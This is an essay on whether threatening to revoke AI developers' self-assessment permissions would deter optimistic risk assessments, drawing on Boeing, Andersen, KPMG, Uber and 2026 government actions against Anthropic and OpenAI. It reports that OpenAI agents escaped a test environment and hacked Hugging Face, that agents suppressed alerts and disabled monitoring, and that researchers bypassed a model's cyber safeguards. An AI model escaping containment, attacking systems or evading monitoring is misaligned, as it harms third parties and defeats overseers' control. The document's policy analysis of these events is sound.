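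The FAA already had this power when Boeing developed the 737 MAX. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the flight controls, including MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing withheld key information about MCAS, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX Report May Boost Effort to Reform U.S. Airplane Certification* (2020). In 2021 the inspector general's office added that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. That crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, and a second in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

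The FAA had known for years that Boeing's compliance was poor. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million and signed a five-year settlement. The agreement (FAA, 2015) covered internal audits, the quality of Boeing's submissions and the accuracy of its employees' sign-offs. Near the end of the five years, an FAA lawyer told Boeing that it had failed to meet half of the ten terms still pending and in some cases had got worse, according to The Day's *FAA fines Boeing $5.4 million* (2021).

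The FAA (2020) also alleged that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, or had interfered with their work. Boeing settled this and another case for $1.21 million, which brought its FAA penalties in early 2021 to $6.6 million, or about 0.01% of a year's revenue. After reviewing the evidence again, the FAA dropped an allegation that Boeing had retaliated against a manager for reporting such pressure, and it reduced the penalty by $33,333 under the published settlement (FAA, 2021). In that settlement, both sides agreed that preventing interference is essential to Boeing's qualifications to keep its delegation. The FAA had therefore put the threat of revocation in writing, but it had made little use of measures between a trivial fine and revocation.

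After the crashes the FAA took several different measures, and only some of them kept aircraft from customers.

| Measure | Period | Effect on deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the MAX | March 2019 to November 2020 | Stopped them |
| FAA issues every MAX airworthiness certificate | November 2019 to September 2025 | Continued once the grounding ended |
| Second halt to 787 deliveries | May 2021 to August 2022 | Stopped them |
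| FAA issues every 787 airworthiness certificate | Announced February 2022, until September 2025 | Continued once the halt ended |
| Cap on MAX production | From early 2024 | Limited output to 38 a month at first, 47 by summer 2026 |

An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, and issuing it is the last step before delivery. The regulator's takeover of this step corresponds to revocation in the AI scheme, but it did far less damage than the grounding, which was a restriction on one product.

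Both revocations came after deliveries had already stopped, so they added little disruption. When the FAA took over the MAX certificates, Boeing could not deliver any MAX, and an analyst thought it might have 386 of them in storage by the end of the year (Fortune, 2019). In its letter, the FAA cited this backlog as a reason, since nobody had foreseen anything like it when the FAA granted the authority. The conditions for getting the authority back included fully functional quality control (AIN, 2019). Boeing had also suspended 787 deliveries the May before the FAA revoked its authority over that aircraft (Shepardson and Johnson, 2022). The flaws behind the 787 halts included unacceptable gaps between fuselage panels (Michigan Public, 2022). A regulator may well be most willing to revoke authority just after a disaster, when doing so can no longer prevent it.

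The FAA took back inspection at the end of the production line, but the most serious failures were in the design of MCAS and Boeing's assessment of it. Even a perfect inspection would have passed the aircraft. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency audited and flight-tested the redesigned software, and outside experts reviewed the changes, before it lifted the grounding. But Boeing kept its wider ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

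The FAA's own inspection was not a reliable substitute either. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the plane about two months earlier, when FAA staff were issuing every MAX certificate. Later that year, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective. An expert panel on the delegation system made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Revocation protects the public only if the regulator's checks are better than the firm's, and an AI regulator that had dismissed its own testers would be in the same position as the FAA.

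The FAA returned the authority cautiously. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Aviación al Día's *FAA to allow Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX* (2025) noted that this would not increase deliveries. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) said that eight months of data showed comparable findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates for both aircraft from 20 July. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that government inspectors will still oversee the factories.

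I'd-be-caught weeks are a good test of ability and a weaker test of honesty.

Boeing's staff knew that the FAA would compare their findings with its own, so the results are weak evidence of how they would inspect without that check. Both sets of inspectors could also miss the same faults. Still, an AI regulator could copy the design by assessing every second model itself before restoring a developer's permission.

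Boeing's production seems to have improved by 2026, but we can't credit revocation alone, because Boeing also faced a production cap, a federal criminal case and furious airlines in the same years. The FAA also had its own reason to hand the task back. Each time, it said that its inspectors could then spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they could find defects sooner. The agency could do the task without Boeing's inspectors, but only by doing less oversight elsewhere.

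### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

Prosecutors had no such partial measure for the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2001 Andersen paid $7 million to settle charges over its audits of the trash collection company Waste Management, and accepted a court order against further violations. Within months its staff were destroying documents about another client, the failing energy company Enron. The Justice Department indicted the firm in March 2002, and in June a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies.

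The authorities could take away Andersen's right to audit companies listed in the United States by securing a conviction. Many clients left before the verdict, because an auditor depends on its reputation and the indictment was enough to ruin Andersen's. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but the firm had already collapsed.

Andersen's clients moved to other auditors, so the disruption to them was temporary, but the effect on competition lasted. GAO reported in 2003 that Andersen's dissolution and earlier mergers had left four firms auditing more than 78% of US public companies, and that those companies accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales. Destroying one large firm had made the public more dependent on the remaining ones, which made a threat to shut down another less credible.

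In 2005 KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax through fraudulent shelters. The Justice Department charged the firm but agreed to defer prosecution. KPMG paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor, while its audit practice continued. The department dropped the charge in 2007.

Many people believe that prosecutors spared KPMG because they feared leaving only three large audit firms. There is some support for this. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said when he announced the agreement that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. It is hard to see how KPMG's conviction would have touched the national economy except through its audits. The shortage of alternatives was also real. In a survey that GAO published in 2008, 82% of large public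 companies saw their choice of auditor as limited to three firms or fewer, and that was with all four still in business. (Auditors may not sell certain other services to companies they audit, so a company that buys consulting from one of the four may have to rule it out.)

But prosecutors may have had other reasons to spare KPMG a trial. KPMG had admitted wrongdoing, whereas Andersen fought the charge. The shelters came from KPMG's tax business, while Andersen had obstructed an inquiry into its audit work. Prosecutors were also making similar agreements with companies that had many more competitors, such as the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb in 2005, because Andersen's collapse had shown them that an indictment could destroy any company. Fear of leaving only three firms in the market probably played a part, but nobody can say whether KPMG would have faced trial if there had been ten.

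In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million because staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and had revised the paperwork for those audits. The misconduct happened about a decade after the agreement, so it is weak evidence about the agreement's effects. But it is relevant to retesting a random selection of an AI developer's results, which works only if the developer can't find out the selection in advance.

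### Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL) licenses London's minicab operators and must be satisfied that each is "fit and proper". An operator can't trade without a licence, so refusing one amounts to shutting the operator down. TfL granted Uber a five-year licence in 2012 and declined to renew it in September 2017. *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019) lists the reasons. Uber had misled TfL in 2014 about how it took bookings, it had software called Greyball that could help it evade regulators, and it had shown a lack of corporate responsibility over public safety.

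Uber kept operating throughout, because an operator may keep trading until its appeals run out. In January 2018 it was still disputing TfL's complaints, but by the hearing in June it accepted that TfL had been justified in refusing it a licence, and had brought in new governance arrangements. Elvidge (2018), in *First witness statement of T Elvidge*, had already admitted mistakes on the company's behalf. The Chief Magistrate granted a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years, on condition that Uber kept up an independent procedure for checking its own compliance. TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* credits the original refusal with improving Uber's culture and governance.

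Uber now had to find and report its own failures, much as an AI developer would, and it soon handled one badly. From August 2018, unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and picked up passengers, according to the Westminster Magistrates' Court judgment in *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020). Uber reported the first case in November 2018 on a form that did not mention fraud. Its engineers thought that they had fixed the fault and that it affected only one version of the app, so their audit missed 13 drivers. In May 2019 Uber gave TfL the impression that the problem was solved while it was still investigating. Uber needed four audits to identify all 24 drivers, who had made 14,788 trips.

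The judge found no cover-up and called Uber's reports "misplaced optimism rather than an attempt to mislead". If that is right, the staff believed an optimistic assessment while their company was on a short licence that it badly wanted to renew. Uber had reorganised its board because of the threat of losing its licence, but the threat had not led its engineers to check whether their fix worked. The board didn't hear of the fraud until March 2019.

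TfL refused Uber a new licence again in November 2019. Uber kept operating under 20 conditions, as TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) explains. Consultants working for TfL had found Uber's handling of software changes below standard. Uber changed its procedures and hired KPMG to review them, and TfL then hired another firm to check KPMG's work. In September 2020 the court granted Uber an 18-month licence. TfL granted a 30-month licence in March 2022, according to The Independent, and another in 2024, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024).

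The evidence is mixed on whether TfL's threat, which it never fully carried out, changed Uber's conduct. Breaches of the rules fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020, and Uber's chair conceded in court that the consultants' critical report had sped up improvements. But Uber had started its programme to eliminate breaches in February 2019, before the second refusal. Londoners also took far fewer trips in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic, and TfL had found inaccurate and inconsistent data in Uber's compliance reports. *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, by Gouriet and Holland, stresses that Uber committed a "catalogue of breaches" during the 15-month licence, when it had most reason to behave. Gouriet and Holland represented London's taxi drivers, who wanted Uber gone, but the same evidence went unchallenged in court.

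My-reading aside, the pattern is one of faster repairs after discovery and little extra care beforehand.

The appeal rules encourage operators to delay reform. The court decides whether the operator is fit on the day of the hearing, so Uber could lose the argument about its past conduct and still keep its licence by fixing the problems before the hearing. It paid for the reforms and for £374,770 of TfL's legal costs in the second case, far less than losing London would have cost it. An AI developer that could win back its permission by correcting an assessment before the appeal would have little reason to get the assessment right the first time.

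Short licences have the advantage that a regulator can let them expire instead of revoking them. TfL never had to start a revocation, because Uber's licence would run out unless Uber could satisfy TfL or a court that it deserved another. A self-assessment permission that expired every year would have the same advantage, at least until renewal became a formality.

### Dependence, disruption and discovery

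| Case | What the authority depended on | Disruption | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Boeing's technical knowledge and inspectors | Little from revocation, a great deal from the grounding | About 19 months from approval of the MAX to the first crash |
| Andersen and KPMG | A supply of firms able to audit large companies | Andersen closed; KPMG's audits continued | Years, for Enron's accounts and for the tax shelters |
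| Uber | Uber's own records of drivers and trips | None to the service during the appeals | About three months to the first report of photo fraud, a year to its full extent |

Dependence alone did not stop the authorities from acting. The FAA depended on Boeing more heavily than TfL did on Uber, but it still kept the power to issue airworthiness certificates to itself for years, because Boeing could keep producing planes in the meantime. TfL could refuse Uber a licence twice because the law let Uber keep operating while it appealed. The Justice Department did destroy Andersen, but three years later it chose a penalty for KPMG that let the firm keep auditing. Authorities were more willing to act when the service would continue, which fits the argument for limited revocation.

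Limited disruption did not speed up the discovery of errors. The FAA came to understand MCAS after a crash, and TfL first heard of the photo fraud from Uber. Neither regulator found the error by checking the firm's assessment, although both had the legal power to do so.

### The selection problem

Cases like these become famous because something went badly wrong, while successful deterrence leaves no event to study. They therefore make deterrence look worse than it is. Suppose that 20 firms with a self-assessment permission would file optimistic assessments if they had nothing to fear. The threat of revocation deters 15 of them, and two of the other five end in scandal. A study of the two scandals would find that the threat failed both times, though it worked on three quarters of the firms that needed it. If the threat had deterred nobody, there might have been eight scandals, and the failure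 rate among them would also have been 100%.

Case histories also make regulators look tougher than they are, because revocations make the news and decisions to leave a firm alone usually don't. In 2015 the FAA could have withdrawn some of Boeing's authority but settled instead. Without the crashes, hardly anyone outside the industry would know about that choice, and other agencies must have made similar choices that nobody has written up.

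The Boeing case is enough to show that a regulator can revoke part of a dominant firm's authority, but an AI developer can't use one case to estimate how likely revocation is. For that estimate, researchers would need the records of all the companies to which the FAA delegates such work, including the dozens that never appear in the news. They could check whether those companies reported more of their own faults after November 2019, when Boeing lost the authority to issue the certificates, though the crashes alone may have prompted any increase.

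## The AI record: what governments did when they moved against leading developers

Some governments have already been willing to interrupt AI developers' business. The table lists five cases. None was a revocation, because no developer held a self-assessment permission, and officials did not establish in any of them that a risk assessment had been too favourable. The cases are therefore evidence of whether governments will act against developers they rely on and how much disruption they will accept, but not of whether such action makes assessments more honest.

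| Action | Power | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority against OpenAI, 2023 | EU privacy law | ChatGPT in Italy | About four weeks | OpenAI changed its privacy notices and age checks |
| Pentagon against Anthropic, 2026 | Procurement security law | Military use of Claude, and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work | Since March | One court upheld it in September; another had struck down a parallel measure |
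| Commerce Department against Anthropic, 2026 | Export controls | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users | 12 June to 1 July | New safeguards and promises of cooperation |
| White House and OpenAI, 2026 | None (a request) | General release of GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | Release after government tests |
| California against OpenAI, 2026 | State law, including public nuisance | Nothing so far | Since 16 November | Still in court |

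### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US Defense Department was an Anthropic customer when it turned against the company. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

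Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the appeal court's opinion. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

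The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September an appeal court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

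Dependence on Claude didn't stop the Pentagon from acting, although it may have slowed the removal. The 180 days ran out in early September, but Huamani (2026) wrote three weeks later, in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude. The litigation may also explain some of the delay. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, having signed contracts of up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and xAI in July.

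The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, and it punished the company because it wanted to use them. The usual worry is different: that a regulator that depends on a developer will overlook the developer's faults. The Pentagon would have had no complaint against a developer that understated its models' risks but accepted every military use. Dependence may therefore affect which developers a government punishes as well as how often it punishes them.

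The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, two months after the designation (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The whole Pentagon contract was worth about 0.02% of that valuation. The ban on contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work must have cost more, but nobody has published a figure.

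### Fable goes offline

The Commerce Department's action in June was much more disruptive. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

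At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it turned both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script that called Fable about once a minute, and his log (2026) records the first failure at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The error message told users to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

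Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without notice or consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal basis plausible, though nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. One rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered all foreign nationals. It is also doubtful that answering a prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model itself. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

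The order worked despite its doubtful legal basis. Uber could keep operating in London during its appeals, whereas Anthropic lost its newest models the same evening. Going to court would probably have taken longer than fixing the problem to the government's satisfaction.

The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities and allowed routine defensive work. It later tested other models on the one case in which Fable had written code to exploit a vulnerability, and all of them could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so others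 could repeat them.

If Sacks is right, Anthropic assessed its safeguards optimistically, and the order is the closest any government has come to punishing a developer for that. On Anthropic's account, the government withdrew a model whose weaknesses the company had described accurately. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that there would be narrow ways round the safeguards. I lean towards Anthropic's account on the public evidence, but the government never published its evidence.

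On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

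Fable's withdrawal is good evidence that a government will accept disruption, but the model was only three days old, so few businesses can have depended on it. Those that did could use Opus 4.8 instead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients mainly about software that switches to the newest model automatically. A government would find it much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had spent a year building into their systems. Even in Fable's case, Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry.

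The Pentagon gave its own staff up to 180 days to stop using Claude, while Commerce gave Anthropic's customers no time. A few weeks' notice might have let Anthropic build a nationality check and keep its American users. It would also have left the supposed flaw open in the meantime, so a regulator can't always offer a delay.

### A request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the Fable order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's own assessment had placed the model's cyber capabilities below "critical", the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI still limited access to about 20 companies that the government had approved, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful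 new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public release began on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and said companies alone decide when to release their models. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which by Sacks's account had turned down a similar request.

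Of the episodes in the table, this one had effects most like those of revoking a self-assessment permission. The developer's own finding was not enough, and the government tested the new model itself while older models stayed available. Customers lost almost nothing, and the government faced little resistance. This supports the argument that a regulator will find it easier to use a penalty that affects only future models.

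However, OpenAI had done nothing to provoke the request. It also lost only 13 days, which would be a weak penalty. In the example from the theory section, revocation costs the developer $2 billion. If revocation meant a two-week delay for each of the next five models, each delay would have to cost $400 million to reach that total. That seems high, because many customers would keep paying for the old model while they waited.

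### After the Hugging Face break-in

Less than two weeks after releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI announced that some of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This failure was far more serious than anything Amazon had reported about Fable. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The independent evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

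The federal government's public response was mild. The White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*), and the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). No federal agency is publicly known to have fined OpenAI or restricted its models over the break-in. In September OpenAI and its competitors signed the voluntary White House accord. In mid-October Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were still pressing the administration for mandatory safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

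The government took Fable offline over a demonstration but did little in public about a real attack. The law may partly explain the difference. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and it would be hard to prove that OpenAI intended its agents to do this. Lawmakers and legal experts were still debating in October whether that law, consumer protection rules or a new statute should apply, according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Export controls were also a poor fit, because the attack came from experimental models inside OpenAI and not from foreign customers. Officials may also have put pressure on OpenAI in private.

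A developer estimating q, the chance of a penalty after discovery, would still notice that the government's willingness to act seems to have depended much more on which power was available and on its relations with the company than on how much harm had occurred.

California did act, though it took four months. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the break-in "entirely foreseeable". Bonta wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). That could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

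Of the five cases, this one has the most to do with honesty, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. The suit also shows that regulators don't always protect local firms, since OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. But Bonta has not asked the court to switch ChatGPT off, so he can be tough on a local employer with little disruption to the Californians who use its product.

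OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta himself called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". US bank regulators accepted a similar defence in 2020, when they cancelled exceptions that had hit many banks at once. If the court or a future regulator accepts this defence for AI, developers will be safest from penalties when they all make the same mistake.

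### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Economists have had to go back to 2023 to measure what happens when an AI service disappears. On 30 March that year, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

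In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. They tracked more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about 50% over the first two business days and then recovered. Internet searches for ways to get round the block rose sharply, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

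In a later version of the study, with daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky instead found that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban. Experienced programmers became less productive, but only on routine tasks. The results changed too much with more data to support a precise estimate. But both versions suggest that the ban caused programmers no large and lasting loss, at least while it was easy to evade.

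In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of Italian firms more and less exposed to generative AI. The more exposed firms had returns about 9% lower during the ban. Losing a four-month-old chatbot for four weeks can hardly have reduced a company's value by 9%. Investors may have expected Italy to restrict AI for much longer, or the exposed firms may have done worse that month for unrelated reasons.

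Neither study is a good guide to a shutdown in 2026. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in late 2023. Many of them now leave agents to work for hours on tasks they used to do themselves, and some companies run such agents inside their own products. A programmer who lost ChatGPT in 2023 could go back to searching the web, but a company that has reorganised its customer service around a model may have nobody left to do the work.

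Evasion would also be harder. Italians could pretend to be in another country because ChatGPT was still running everywhere else, but Anthropic turned off Fable in every country. However, users in 2026 have far more alternatives than Italians had in 2023, and how much a shutdown would hurt them depends largely on how quickly they could switch.

### Could a government manage without a particular developer?

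In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models or to those of competitors. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* pointed out that a frozen model sends paying customers elsewhere. Competitors gain from this, and the loss falls mainly on the developer, which suits a regulator that wants to punish that firm. From 26 to 30 June, Anthropic and OpenAI both had their newest models under restriction, and customers carried on with slightly older ones.

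Customers cannot always switch easily to another developer's model. Moving an agent can mean rewriting its instructions and repeating months of checks, and a hospital or bank may need approval for the change. If a regulator had to take several developers' current models offline for the same flaw, the remaining developers might not have enough computing power to serve everybody. The availability of alternatives therefore adds much more credibility to a threat against one developer than to a threat against several at once.

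Governments also depend on developers for capabilities that a rival model can't easily replace. When Commerce eased its order in June, it first restored Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, which the government evidently wanted back within two weeks. Anthropic said the approved users were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). They wanted Mythos because it was better than other models at finding weaknesses in software.

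Regulators also depend on developers for technical knowledge. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's experts close by, and Anthropic has promised its own staff and computing power for government tests. This help may well improve the tests, but a developer could make a regulator's work harder by withdrawing it just when the regulator is considering a penalty. In the Fable case, though, the warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models. If developers examine one another's models, a regulator has another source of expertise, provided that it takes into account what each developer stands to gain.

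Fear of foreign competition helps the developers. US officials don't want to lose ground to China, and a long freeze on an American model gives Chinese developers time to catch up. This fear didn't prevent the orders of 2026, but it may help explain why the two June restrictions ended within three weeks.

Developers can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might cease operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California while Bonta was examining the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied that it intended to move. In October Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. He sued the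 company thirteen months later.

A developer's threat to leave, like a regulator's threat to revoke, is believable only if whoever makes it would want to carry it out. Leaving the EU would mean giving up a market of about 450 million people to competitors. Moving a headquarters out of California would cost less in sales, but California could still apply its rules to any company that served Californians. A threat to withhold a single product is more believable. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU an AI model that handles images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. A regulator that revokes a permission should probably expect developers to delay some products but stay in the market.

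### Accurate reports or good relations

The events of 2026 also support a different objection to the scheme. If officials can punish a developer for reasons unrelated to its risk assessments, the developer may learn to please officials instead of reporting accurately.

In the theory section's example, an optimistic assessment gains the developer $400 million but carries a 30% risk of a $2 billion loss, so it doesn't pay if the regulator always revokes after discovery and never otherwise. If officials also revoke 40% of permissions for political reasons, whatever the assessments say, an honest developer has a 40% chance of losing its permission and an optimistic one has a 58% chance. Optimism then adds 18 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $360 million, which is less than the $400 million gain. With these numbers, the threat no longer deters optimism once the chance of arbitrary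 revocation exceeds one third.

Favouritism can do as much damage. Suppose revocation is never arbitrary, but a developer on good terms with officials has only a 50% chance of revocation after they discover an error. Its expected loss from optimism falls to $300 million, so it could spend up to $100 million on good relations, file the optimistic assessment and still gain.

Some evidence suggests that a developer's relations with the administration mattered in 2026. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. When Commerce issued the Fable order, Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But the White House asked OpenAI for restraint ten days later, and the Washington appeal court accepted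 the Pentagon's reasons. Politics may not have decided either case, but a competitor could reasonably have concluded that being on bad terms with the administration was dangerous.

Anthropic's behaviour afterwards is harder to interpret. It promised to set up teams for "shared government priorities". That looks like an effort to please the administration, and Bove notes that open hostility could have hindered Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic also promised to let the government test its models and safeguards before release. Whatever the company's motives, this testing should make an optimistic assessment harder to hide and could give the regulator better information.

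California's lawsuit creates a related problem because Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that reads the complaint might publish less. It might instead make more modest promises, since Bonta's claim of deception rests on the gap between what OpenAI promised and what it knew. That would be more honest, and a regulator could encourage it by treating a fault more leniently when the developer had reported it first.

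Clear standards would leave less room for arbitrary decisions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent and based on technical facts. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on added capability, because much weaker models could do the same things.

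A published scale of this kind would let outsiders see whether a regulator treated two developers alike. It would also make revocation slower and easier to contest. An AI regulator with as much discretion as the FAA has over Boeing could act on a strong suspicion, but developers would have to trust it not to punish them over a grudge. If developers write the scale themselves, they have an interest in making their own faults look minor.

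## How late discovery of errors weakens the threat

A regulator can revoke a permission only after it learns that an assessment was wrong. In the theory section's example, a discovery lag of about 1.8 years made optimism profitable even if revocation was certain to follow. That figure applies to a developer that discounts future losses at a steady rate. Criminologists have studied how people actually respond to threats of punishment, but they know much less about the effect of delay than about the effect of the chance of being caught.

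### Certain, severe and swift punishment

Nagin's *Deterrence* sums up several reviews of research on deterring crime. Longer prison sentences seem to deter little additional crime. In Florida, offending hardly fell when young people turned 18 and became liable to much harsher penalties. California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes, but it took the threat of 25 years or more in prison. The evidence that extra policing deters crime is stronger. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled patrols at places with a lot of crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

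Nagin adds that this evidence concerns the chance of getting caught, not the chance of punishment afterwards. In the deterrence inequality, it supports raising p but leaves the effect of q largely unmeasured. A regulator still can't let q fall to zero, since people fear getting caught partly because they expect to be punished.

Few researchers have studied the speed of punishment, which is hard to measure. Nagin points out that even the theory is ambiguous, because an offender may prefer to get a prison sentence over with. A fine is simpler, because paying later is always better. Revocation costs a developer money, so it resembles a fine, but a fast-growing developer's permission may be worth more every year. If L grows by 25% a year, that growth exactly cancels an annual discount factor of 0.8, and delay alone doesn't weaken the threat.

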